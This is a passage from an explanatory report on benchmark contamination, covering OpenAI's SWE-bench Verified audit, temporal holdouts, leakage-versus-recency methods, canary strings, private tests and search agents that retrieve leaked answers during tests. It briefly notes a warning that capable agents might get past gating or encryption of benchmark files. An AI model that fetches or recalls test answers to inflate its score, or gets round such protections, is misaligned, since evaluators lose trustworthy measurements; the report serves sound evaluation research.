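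The code data leave almost nothing to compare. ERNIE failed to recite only six HumanEval problems, and it solved all six. MiMo solved about 98% of the problems it did not recite, close to its overall score. Either exposure hardly helped on such easy problems, or the models had also memorized solutions to the problems they did not recite. Anti-Hack scores and comparisons between recited and other items cannot distinguish these explanations.

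### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Recitation also occurs on harder coding tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems based on bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. The bug reports, the project code and the original programmers' fixes are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to elicit information about it from the model being tested. GPT-5 was given the problem's description, fix and tests, and could change its approach after each reply. One automatic judge rated the replies for signs of contamination. For the strongest cases, another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. The researchers then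 manually reviewed the examples they published.

For at least some tasks, all three models reproduced an original fix or exact details of a problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers.

OpenAI does not say how many problems each model could recite, so the audit shows that models were exposed to the problems but does not give a value for c. Fifteen turns of questioning by a model that knows the answer are also much more likely to draw out memorized material than ordinary use of the benchmark. The same procedure found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, the newer test that OpenAI now recommends instead, but the cases were rarer and weaker, and no model reproduced a complete fix exactly.

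In the same audit, experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six reviewing each problem. They found serious flaws, unrelated to training data, in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular details of the code and rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, they checked for features the description did not mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

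The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, not much above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

Exposure to a benchmark also helps a model more when the tests are flawed. One hidden test requires a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A skilled programmer could fix the bug and still fail, while a model that had memorized the original fix could use the right name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description did not, and linked it to approximately the right version of the software. The model could have learned this from public release notes.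 Such knowledge is useful in programming, but here it helped the model predict what the tests required.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Flawed tests may have hidden some of the real progress in coding, while models may have raised the score by recalling the fixes. The audit does not include the figures needed to separate these effects.

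## Testing on questions newer than the training data

Evaluators can guard against contamination without access to the training text by using a temporal holdout, a test made only of questions that appeared after a model's training cutoff.

LiveCodeBench, a well-known code benchmark, collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder and records the date of each contest. A model writes a program for each problem, and its pass@1 score is the share of its programs that pass all of the problem's tests. Because the project keeps adding contests, users can pick problems that are newer than the model they are testing.

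The dates also allow a simple check for contamination. An auditor compares a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, and takes a drop on the later ones as a sign that the model had memorised some of the earlier ones. In 2023, Roberts and colleagues treated the cutoffs of OpenAI's GPT models as a natural experiment. Using problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, they found that the models' success depended on a problem's release date and on how often it appeared on GitHub, which they took as strong evidence of contamination. But Zhang and Stadie argue that a drop after the cutoff can also have causes other than contamination.

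### How models fail the check without any leaked answers

Zhang and Stadie divide a score on dated questions into skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the test is supposed to measure. Recency is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close a question is to the training cutoff. For example, a model's training data may cover the candidates and polls for an election held a month after the cutoff, but may cover neither for an election two years later. Leakage is memory of the outcome.

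They separated recency from leakage with questions from ForecastBench, which collects yes-or-no questions about future events. Their set had 1,646 questions that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. They scored each forecast by its Brier loss:

Brier loss = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect forecast has a loss of 0 and the worst forecast has a loss of 1. The model's score is the loss of a crowd forecast made before the outcome was known, minus the model's loss, so a model that beats the crowd gets a positive score.

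Five leading models answered only questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in their training data. Even so, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that all four were contaminated.

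The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only a few months. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same months, March to July 2026, none of the gaps was significant, and GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap had depended on the length of the period the questions covered.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found a similar effect in much simpler conditions. They trained small models on web text from a single year and tested each one on text from every year. The models did best on text from nearby years, and their performance fell faster for newer text than for older text. A temporal holdout always tests the harder case, text newer than the training data.

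They also found that time trends can run in opposite directions across subjects. Two GPT-5.6 models did worse on newer items in a test of predicting scientific citations, but better on newer items in a news test. The news questions end in 2020, so the models' cutoffs cannot explain that trend. If such trends continued past a cutoff, the standard check would suggest contamination in the science test and could miss real contamination in the news test.

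In some tasks, scores drop after the cutoff simply because the models lack newer knowledge. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked models to tell real citations from fabricated ones. Most of the models flagged too many real papers published after their cutoffs as fabricated, because they could not know that the papers existed.

### Why the scores alone cannot measure inflation

Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data from the test itself can separate recency from leakage. Before the cutoff, the two are combined in one number:

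observed loss = honest loss − reduction due to leakage

The honest loss is what the model would have scored without leakage, and the inflation is how far its measured loss falls below that. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.15 on questions from before its training cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. If the model memorised nothing and did better on the earlier questions because its training data covered that period more fully, its honest loss on them was 0.15 and the inflation is zero. If its honest loss was 0.20 in both periods, leakage accounts for the whole difference of 0.05. If the earlier questions were harder, its honest loss on them could have been 0.25, which would make the inflation 0.10.

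Without further assumptions, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85, because the uncontaminated loss could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1. Values near the top of that range are absurd, but ruling them out requires information from outside the test. Adding more questions would only make the estimate of 0.15 more precise.

For the same reason, similar scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a test is free of contamination. Easier questions after the cutoff can hide the benefit of leakage on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie also cite *Test of Time*, a 2026 paper by Terry Jingchen Zhang and colleagues. *Test of Time* found no drop in scores after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written or reworded, even though the tested models had been exposed to the material.

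### Two ways to separate leakage from recency

The first remedy, regression discontinuity, tests for a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so it should help a model about as much with events a week before the cutoff as with events a week after. But the model can only have memorised outcomes from before the cutoff, so the size of any abrupt drop at that date estimates the benefit of leakage there.

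The estimate applies only to questions close to the cutoff. Extending it to older questions requires an assumption about how performance without leakage would have changed over time. The jump at the cutoff can also understate the leakage, because web crawls may contain little text about the last events before the cutoff, and some events just after it may have been nearly certain beforehand.

The second remedy, difference-in-differences, compares the audited model with a control model that has not seen the answers. Suppose the audited model scores 60% on questions from before its training cutoff and 45% on later ones, while the control scores 50% and 44% on the same questions. The control's 6-point drop is attributed to harder questions and outdated knowledge. The remaining 9 points of the audited model's drop are the estimated inflation in its score on the older questions.

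The control does not have to be as good as the audited model, because a constant difference between their scores cancels out. But the method assumes that, without leakage, both scores would change by the same amount. A weak control can break this assumption. If it knows little about any period, its score barely falls on newer questions, and the method counts the effect of recency on the audited model's score as leakage. For example, Zhang and Stadie estimated the inflation of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 0.020 against GPT-5, the control that matched it best, and at 0.055 against the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, though neither estimate was significantly above zero.

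### Testing the remedies on planted leaks

To test whether the methods work, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the second's covered the same topics with the outcomes removed, so both copies gained recent background knowledge but only the first was trained on the answers.

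The number of documents that revealed each outcome varied at random from 0 to 64. When there were none, the two copies performed about equally well. The advantage of the copy with the answers grew with every increase in the number of documents, reaching 0.063 at 64. Its score dropped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the copy without the answers, so the size of the drop did reveal the leak.

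The true average benefit per question was 0.024, however, about half the jump. Most of the planted outcomes (83%) were "no", and training on these leaked answers had made the first copy lean towards "no" on all questions. This did little harm before the cutoff, where "no" was usually right, but it worsened performance on newer questions, where more of the events happened, and so enlarged the jump. A jump in a real model may likewise reflect both inflated performance before the cutoff and worsened performance after it.

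Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that another team had pretrained with and without copies of four multiple-choice benchmarks. One copy of an item raised accuracy on it by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. The experiment confirms that repeated exposure inflates scores, but it cannot test whether a method separates leakage from recency because the items have no dates.

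### How much a partial memory is worth

A model may remember something about an outcome without remembering the outcome itself. Zhang and Stadie describe this with a weight, w, that moves the forecast from its honest value towards the truth. At w = 0 the leak has no effect, and at w = 1 the model simply gives the outcome. The reduction in Brier loss is:

reduction = honest loss × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model without leaked information would have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier loss would have been (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. With w = 0.5, the leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, and the loss falls to 0.09. Halving the error removes three quarters of the loss because the Brier score squares the error.

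Contest programming and most mathematics tests work differently, because each answer is either right or wrong. If a model would solve a problem from scratch with probability p and reproduces a memorised solution with probability w, memorisation raises its expected score by w(1 − p). This is the earlier formula for inflation with w in place of c·m, so halving w only halves the gain.

| w | Share of the maximum benefit, Brier-scored forecasts | Share of the maximum benefit, right-or-wrong answers |
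|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A faint memory can therefore distort a forecasting score more, relative to the maximum, than a coding score. Even with equal exposure and recall, scores in two subjects could be inflated by different amounts because their scoring rules differ.

Under both rules, leakage helps most on questions that the model would otherwise get badly wrong. If a model without leaked information gives a 90% chance to an event that happens, leakage can reduce its loss by only 0.01. In the experiment with the two copies, the benefit at 64 documents rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The benefit on the hardest fifth was smaller than the formula predicted because the model used the leaked information less on those questions (w fell from about 0.5 to 0.16).

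### Results for real models

Zhang and Stadie combined the two remedies on LiveCodeBench. They compared each model's score on problems released in the 160 days before its cutoff with its score on problems released in the 160 days after. They then subtracted the change in score between the same two sets of problems for control models with cutoffs in 2025. The control models may have seen problems from both periods, but there was no reason for their scores to drop suddenly at the tested model's cutoff.

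An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an excess drop of 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested. The GPT-4o result held up when the researchers analysed easy, medium and hard problems separately, but Claude's became borderline. With windows shorter than 160 days, GPT-4o's estimate was about the same size but no longer significant.

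These drops are evidence of contamination near the cutoff, but they don't show how much to correct the score on the whole benchmark. When Zhang and Stadie tried to extend the GPT-4o estimate to all older problems, the result ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on how they modelled the trend over time.

Newer models were harder to assess. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2-0905 had estimates close to zero, but the estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.5 to −5.1. It is more likely that the control failed than that exposure made GPT-5 much worse at the older problems.

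A negative estimate means that GPT-5's lead over the controls was larger after its cutoff than before. (Zhang and Stadie describe the controls as improving more than GPT-5 on the later problems, but by their formula that would give a positive estimate.) Later contests tend to be harder, and GPT-5 may have coped with the extra difficulty better than the controls did. Whatever the reason, the models' scores would not have changed equally without leakage, so leakage could have inflated GPT-5's scores by several points without showing up in this comparison. Conversely, a clean model would look contaminated if the harder problems lowered its scores more than the controls' scores.

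On the forecasting questions, four leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with models from other companies. Those comparisons could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller leaks could have gone unnoticed. GPT-5.5, one of the four, could be compared with a better baseline because ForecastBench had kept forecasts that two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's score relative to these forecasts dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, but the drop was larger than any that Zhang and Stadie found at dates without a cutoff.

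The archived forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes, but a recent model from another company may have memorised some of those outcomes. Few subjects have such an archive.

### One cutoff date does not fit every subject

All of these methods depend on knowing when a model's knowledge ends, and a single published cutoff date can be misleading. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a particular source as the date to which its knowledge of that source extends.

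To measure the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of its most edited pages and collected a version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how predictable each version was to a model, averaged the results by month, and took the month with the most predictable text as the effective cutoff. Fu and colleagues found that predictability is a poor guide to exposure when the texts differ in topic, but most of the comparison here is between versions of the same page.

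Models trained on the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in that collection. The RedPajamas model family best matched Wikipedia versions from 2019, although its training data included a copy from March 2023. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still matched versions from around January 2020 because other sites had reproduced the articles.

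Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatches. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, and the filters that developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. Several old versions of a page can therefore outweigh one recent version.

The study covered only Wikipedia and *The New York Times* and did not measure effective cutoffs by subject, though subjects draw on different sources. If a model's programming data runs up to its published cutoff while most of its legal data is three years older, the standard check would treat law questions from the three years before the cutoff as exposed when most were not. Law scores before and after the cutoff could then be similar even if the model had memorised many older law questions.

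Post-training can also give a model more recent data in one subject than in another. Zhang and Stadie's methods assume a model has had no further training on material from after the cutoff. Kimi K3.1 Pro's exposure to the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, probably came from post-training, so a cutoff date based only on the pretraining data would not reflect it. The problem is probably greatest in mathematics and code, because developers have more reason to cover them in post-training.

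### Old answers in models that know the new ones

A model can also have newer knowledge without using it by default. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) studies this using a reform that changed thousands of facts at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced its 10,035 wards (the study's term for local units) with 3,321.

One study asked 67 models which province certain places belong to. At least 20 showed knowledge of a provincial reform by giving the new province for at least half of the test addresses when the question mentioned the reform. But when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the old addresses. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised that share to as much as 100%.

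The models were also more accurate on the major changes than on the details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province for every old province that had merged into one with a different name. For individual wards that had been renamed, GPT-6 gave the new name only 40% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 65% and Claude Fable 5.1 46%, even when the question mentioned the reform.

Asking a model about recent facts is therefore a risky way to work out its effective cutoff in a subject. Many of these models would seem to have no information from after June 2025 if the question were plain, but would seem up to date on provinces, though not on wards, if it included a date. An outdated answer does not prove that the training data lacked the newer fact, so it does not prove that the data lacked test questions from the same period.

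### Kernel bugs and interactive contest problems

Two recent coding benchmarks seem to disagree about whether models do worse on problems newer than their training data. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) built Live-kBench from bugs that crash the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its first version has 534 bugs that developers fixed between June 2024 and December 2025. The researchers measured how often an AI agent stopped the crash and how often a language model judged its fix to be essentially the same as the developer's.

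The table gives the results, in percent, for an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, whose published cutoff is January 2025. The agent made ten attempts at each bug.

| Measure | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Crash stopped, average attempt | 77.8 | 72.9 |
| Same fix as the developer, average attempt | 16.7 | 13.6 |
| Crash stopped in at least one attempt | 92.2 | 88.9 |
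| Same fix in at least one attempt | 33.0 | 26.3 |

Huang and colleagues report an advantage of "up to 25%" on the older bugs, a relative figure that corresponds to a difference of 6.8 percentage points (33.0% against 26.3%). The pattern does suggest memory. With more attempts, the advantage in stopping crashes shrank, but the advantage in reproducing the developer's fix grew. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also did slightly better on the older bugs by both measures.

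The evidence is not conclusive. The percentages represent 72 of 218 older bugs and 83 of 316 newer ones, and the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). The two groups had similar proportions of small and medium-sized fixes, but 15% of the newer bugs were in parts of the kernel that did not appear among the older ones. The kernel also keeps changing, so a model may know the older code better without having seen the fixes. Huang and colleagues did not use a control model or test for a jump at the cutoff, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of recency from those of leakage.

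Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) found no sudden change in model scores when they limited *InteractBench* to newer problems. The benchmark has 322 contest problems in which a program has to send queries to uncover hidden information. For each year, they averaged a model's scores on all problems released in that year or later. As the starting year moved forward, the average changed gradually for all six models they checked.

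This method could easily miss a break, because each average includes all the problems from its starting year onward. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each of ten years, and a model scores 50% on the first nine years and 30% on the last. The average would slide from 48% to 40% as the starting year moved from the first to the ninth, then drop to 30%. A sudden fall of 20 points would look like a gradual decline followed by a fall of 10. Li and colleagues also did not align the years with each model's cutoff.

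The two results are compatible because Live-kBench found a modest difference that may be partly due to memory, and InteractBench's check was too coarse to rule out a difference of that size.

### Which subjects have dated questions

Temporal holdouts are much easier to build in some subjects than in others. A contest problem has a contest date, a bug fix has the date a developer submitted it, and a forecasting question has the date its outcome became known. The table shows how much dated material would remain for testing a model whose training data ends at the end of January 2025. It includes some of the 12 datasets that Thomas and colleagues used, and gives LiveCodeBench's dates as they stood in Zhang and Stadie's analysis.

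| Subject | Test | Dates covered | Months after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | ForecastBench questions | July 2024 – July 2026 | About 18 |
| Code | Live-kBench | June 2024 – December 2025 | 11 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | May 2023 – April 2025 | 3 |
| Medicine | BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2014–2025 | Up to 11 |
| News | StreamingQA | 2007–2020 | None |
| Law | CLERC (matching legal citations) | 2006–2019 | None |
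| Finance | FinQA | 1999–2019 | None |

For a model with a cutoff in December 2025, only the forecasting questions would still work as a holdout. Every such test expires as new models come out unless someone keeps adding questions. Contest sites and bug trackers routinely produce new problems, many with automated tests. But for a new law test, experts have to write the questions and agree on the answers.

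Law and finance have dated documents, so researchers could extend those datasets. But matching a citation to a court case tests something much narrower than an exam in legal reasoning does. Much textbook knowledge has no useful date. A question written in 2026 about photosynthesis or the French Revolution tests old facts that many older exercises probably test too, so it may still be a semantic duplicate. New contest problems can also reuse old ideas, but their writers at least try to avoid repeating published problems.

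Using new questions in some subjects but not others can distort comparisons between them. Suppose that seeing test questions in training adds 8 points to a model's score on old public tests in both code and law. If researchers replace the code test with new contest problems but keep the old law test, they remove the 8 points from the code score only, which skews the comparison by 8 points in favor of law. A fair comparison needs a new test in each subject that matches the old one in content and difficulty.

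Fresh questions can also distort comparisons between older and newer models. If each model gets the questions released just after its own cutoff, the two tests differ in content and may differ in difficulty. Thomas and colleagues found that predicting a model's LiveCodeBench score for the next month from a 12-month-old result gave more than twice the error of predicting it from the latest result. Giving both models the same questions, all newer than the newer model's cutoff, avoids this problem. But those questions come from further past the older model's cutoff, so its knowledge is more out of date. This would exaggerate the newer model's progress in a subject such as current affairs, but it should matter much less in mathematics, where proofs do not go out of date.

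## Canary strings, private tests and answers found online during a test

Tests made of new questions expire as new models come out. A fixed test can last longer if its questions stay out of training data. Its makers can mark the files so that developers know to remove them, or keep the files private. Both methods work better in some subjects than in others, because they depend on where the questions came from. A model that can search the web during a test may also find answers it never trained on.

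### How a canary string works

A canary string is a random code that test makers put in their files as a marker. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, pioneered the practice in 2022, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong. There are three steps:

1. The makers generate a code and put it in every test file. They ask other people to include it when they write about the tasks.
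2. Developers search their training text for the code and drop every document that contains it.
3. Outsiders ask a finished model to reproduce the code. If it can, some marked text got into its training data.

The BIG-bench code has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows 16³² (about 3 × 10³⁸) combinations, so no model could guess it. But a model with web access could look it up, so the third step works only with search turned off.

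The post lists several models that have reproduced the string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, more recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

A model that reproduces the string has trained on text that contained it, but not necessarily on any BIG-bench question, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. Many later benchmarks built their own codes around the BIG-bench one so that existing filters would catch their files too. This makes contamination harder to diagnose, because a model may have learned the BIG-bench string from a test in a different subject. Even a code unique to one test would not show what share of its questions was exposed (c) or how often exposure corrects a wrong answer (m).

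Failure to reproduce the string proves even less. As with test questions, a model may be unable to recite a string that was in its training data, or it may have trained on copies without the string. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found copies of two benchmarks from which third parties had removed the string. Copies can also lack the string because a translator left out the file header that contained it, or because someone retyped a question from a screenshot that didn't show it.

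### Which tests carry a canary

Test makers can add canary strings only to files they control. Those files include most copies of the questions if the test makers wrote the questions, but very few if they came from an exam, a contest or a code repository that was already public.

| Test | Subject | Where the questions came from | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | Mixed language tasks | Written for the benchmark | In the task files |
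| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Written for the benchmark | In the original, but missing from some copies |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Many academic subjects | Written for the benchmark | In the original, but missing from some copies |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | Written for the benchmark | In the task files |
| AIME | Mathematics | A public school competition | Could cover only the benchmark's own files |
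| MedQA | Medicine | Medical licensing exam questions | Could cover only the benchmark's own files |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | Bug reports and fixes from public projects | Could cover only the benchmark's own files |

Canary filtering can therefore make exposure more uneven. Suppose that 40% of the questions in both a science test and a mathematics test appear in the unfiltered training text, and that filtering removes half of the exposed science questions but none of the mathematics ones. With p = 60% and m = 0.5, inflation falls from 8 points to 4 in science and stays at 8 in mathematics. The filtering adds a 4-point error to a previously fair comparison of the two subjects.

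### What developers say they filter

Anthropic described its filters in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The company removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer tests, it removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token runs with a test. It also removed documents, or whole collections of related documents, that contained the BIG-bench canary string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center.

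Anthropic then searched the remaining data by hand. It found little contamination for many benchmarks, including HLE, but also found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers. HLE carries a canary, while much of the AIME material probably did not, since Anthropic responded by asking people to add canaries to their tests and to model-written answers. The canary may not be the only reason for the difference, because competition problems are also discussed far more online.

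A question about the divisors of 2025 prompted the concern about AIME. The model's working ended in a wrong fraction whose parts add up to 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the working would have led to 237 if the model had not unnecessarily subtracted 1 from a correct total. The model also swapped two of the counts, but this did not affect the total. The leftover material in the training data is stronger evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, Anthropic warned that contamination might have inflated the result.

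It is unclear how Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the BIG-bench string if Anthropic filtered it out. A line break or a change in formatting could have hidden the string from the filter, or text generated by an older model could have included it.

*Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Dave Orr of Google confirmed the company does not filter by canary and instead looks for text that contains benchmark questions. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini calls this the stronger method, because it works even if a copy has lost the string, but would prefer to use both. The post also favours using both, since some benchmark material is hard to filter out efficiently without canaries. Matching questions can fail when the wording changes, and the published filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested missed almost all reworded programming problems.

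Some recent system cards cover filtering in less detail. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on contamination in Anthropic's results for SWE-bench and two tests that use images. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no such section, but it discloses one specific risk. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% on 49 mathematics problems taken from research abstracts posted in June 2026, the month its training data ends, and Anthropic had not checked whether the abstracts were in that data.

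### Private and encrypted tests

Web crawls cannot collect a test that its makers never publish. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps a private set of its ARC-AGI puzzles and reports models' scores on it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.00% on the private set for ARC-AGI-1 and 69.17% on the one for the newer ARC-AGI-2. According to Anthropic, the model had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but had no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. That training may have raised its ARC-AGI-1 score, as it may have for Claude Opus 4.5.

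AI companies also have private tests. Anthropic's Real-World Finance has about 50 tasks, mostly building spreadsheets, and Anthropic notes that no third party has validated it. Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes. OpenAI's audit found so many faults in SWE-bench Verified partly because the bug reports, code and fixes were all available.

Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers also sends private questions to the developer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and that some evaluators withheld their private questions for that reason. The model therefore received no score on those tests.

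The same article reports that Anthropic's safeguards screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Some of Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and elsewhere the system could refuse them. Even on a private test, a biology score might therefore reflect two models or count refusals as failures, while a history score would reflect Fable 5 alone.

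Some test makers only partly protect their questions. GPQA and HLE are "gated" on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, so users have to request access. But Han and colleagues found that people with access had uploaded open copies. Other makers publish encrypted files, which can't be read without a key. This prevents web crawlers from collecting readable questions by accident, but it doesn't prevent a deliberate attempt to read the files. Han and colleagues warned in August 2025 that more capable AI agents might get past simple gating or encryption.

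### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones.

They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and calculated:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the difference

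saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or above). Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error in their index using the square root of the number of questions, to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. A test with 2,500 questions therefore counts as if it had 50. If the top five models on such a test range from 85% to 90%, the index is 0.56, which they class as moderate saturation. With the real number of questions, it would be almost zero. Using the real numbers barely changes the order of the 60 benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay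 in the same category out of five. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

The comparison of public and private benchmarks is weak because only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%.

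More importantly, the index does not measure contamination. In the earlier example, scores ranged from 85% to 90%. If those were the models' true accuracies, and every model had seen 40% of the questions with m at 0.5, the scores would range from 88% to 92% and the index would rise only from 0.56 to 0.64. If only the best model had seen them, its lead would grow and the index would fall to about 0.30. Contamination can therefore make a benchmark look more or less saturated, depending on which models it affects.

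Private benchmarks can also saturate without any leak. Models may really have mastered the task, or developers may have trained them on many similar ones. Akhtar and colleagues favour an explanation similar to the second, that repeated optimisation against a fixed target brings the best models closer together, though they say their data cannot establish the cause. The study gives good reason not to expect a private test to stay useful indefinitely, but it is not evidence that private tests fail to keep answers out of training data.

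### Answers found during the test

A model with web search can find a benchmark's answers online without training on them. Angulo and colleagues classify this as acquired contamination, also known as search-time contamination. The training cutoff does not prevent it, because the search happens after training.

Han and colleagues ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a test of short factual questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face.

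| Test | Contaminated questions | Accuracy on contaminated questions compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | Over 10 points higher for Sonar Pro, about 20 for Sonar Deep Research |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% | No higher, and sometimes lower |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% | About 7 points higher for two agents, 1.3 for the third |

The contaminated questions might have been easier anyway, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. If the drop was that large on HLE, the total effect was small:

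3.4% × 15 points ≈ 0.5 points

Half a point can still matter at the top of a close leaderboard, but it is a small part of the gain from search. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it. On GPQA, search hardly changed the scores, so leaked answers could not have raised them much.

The true rates are probably higher, because the check looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name and missed copies in blogs, papers and elsewhere. Blocking every page published after each benchmark's release lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, which could mean that some of those pages contained leaked questions, or just useful information. The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

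### Leaked answers in six medical benchmarks

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the content of the pages an agent had retrieved as well as their addresses. They distinguish three kinds of leak: search results that point to a benchmark's files, pages that contain the question or its source without the answer, and pages that contain the answer too. A language model judged whether a page contained the answer. On one hand-labelled benchmark, it caught 83.3% of the answer leaks with no false positives.

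Most of the tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba. The table gives the share of questions for which it found the answer and its accuracy in percent. The last column shows its accuracy with those questions excluded, calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Answer found | Without search | With search | With search, leaked questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
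| MMLU (medical subjects) | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| HLE (149 medical questions) | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 |

Exposure varied 26-fold within a single subject. MedMCQA is one of the older tests, and exam preparation sites and forums often repost questions like these. Yet leaving out the leaked questions lowers the MedMCQA score by only 2.4 points, compared with the 14.9 points that search added.

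This subtraction may understate the effect. An agent that is stuck searches for longer and has more chances to come across the answer, so the leaked questions may be harder than average. If the agent would have answered only 72.5% of them correctly without the leak, which was its overall score without search, then the inflation on MedMCQA was 5.4 points.

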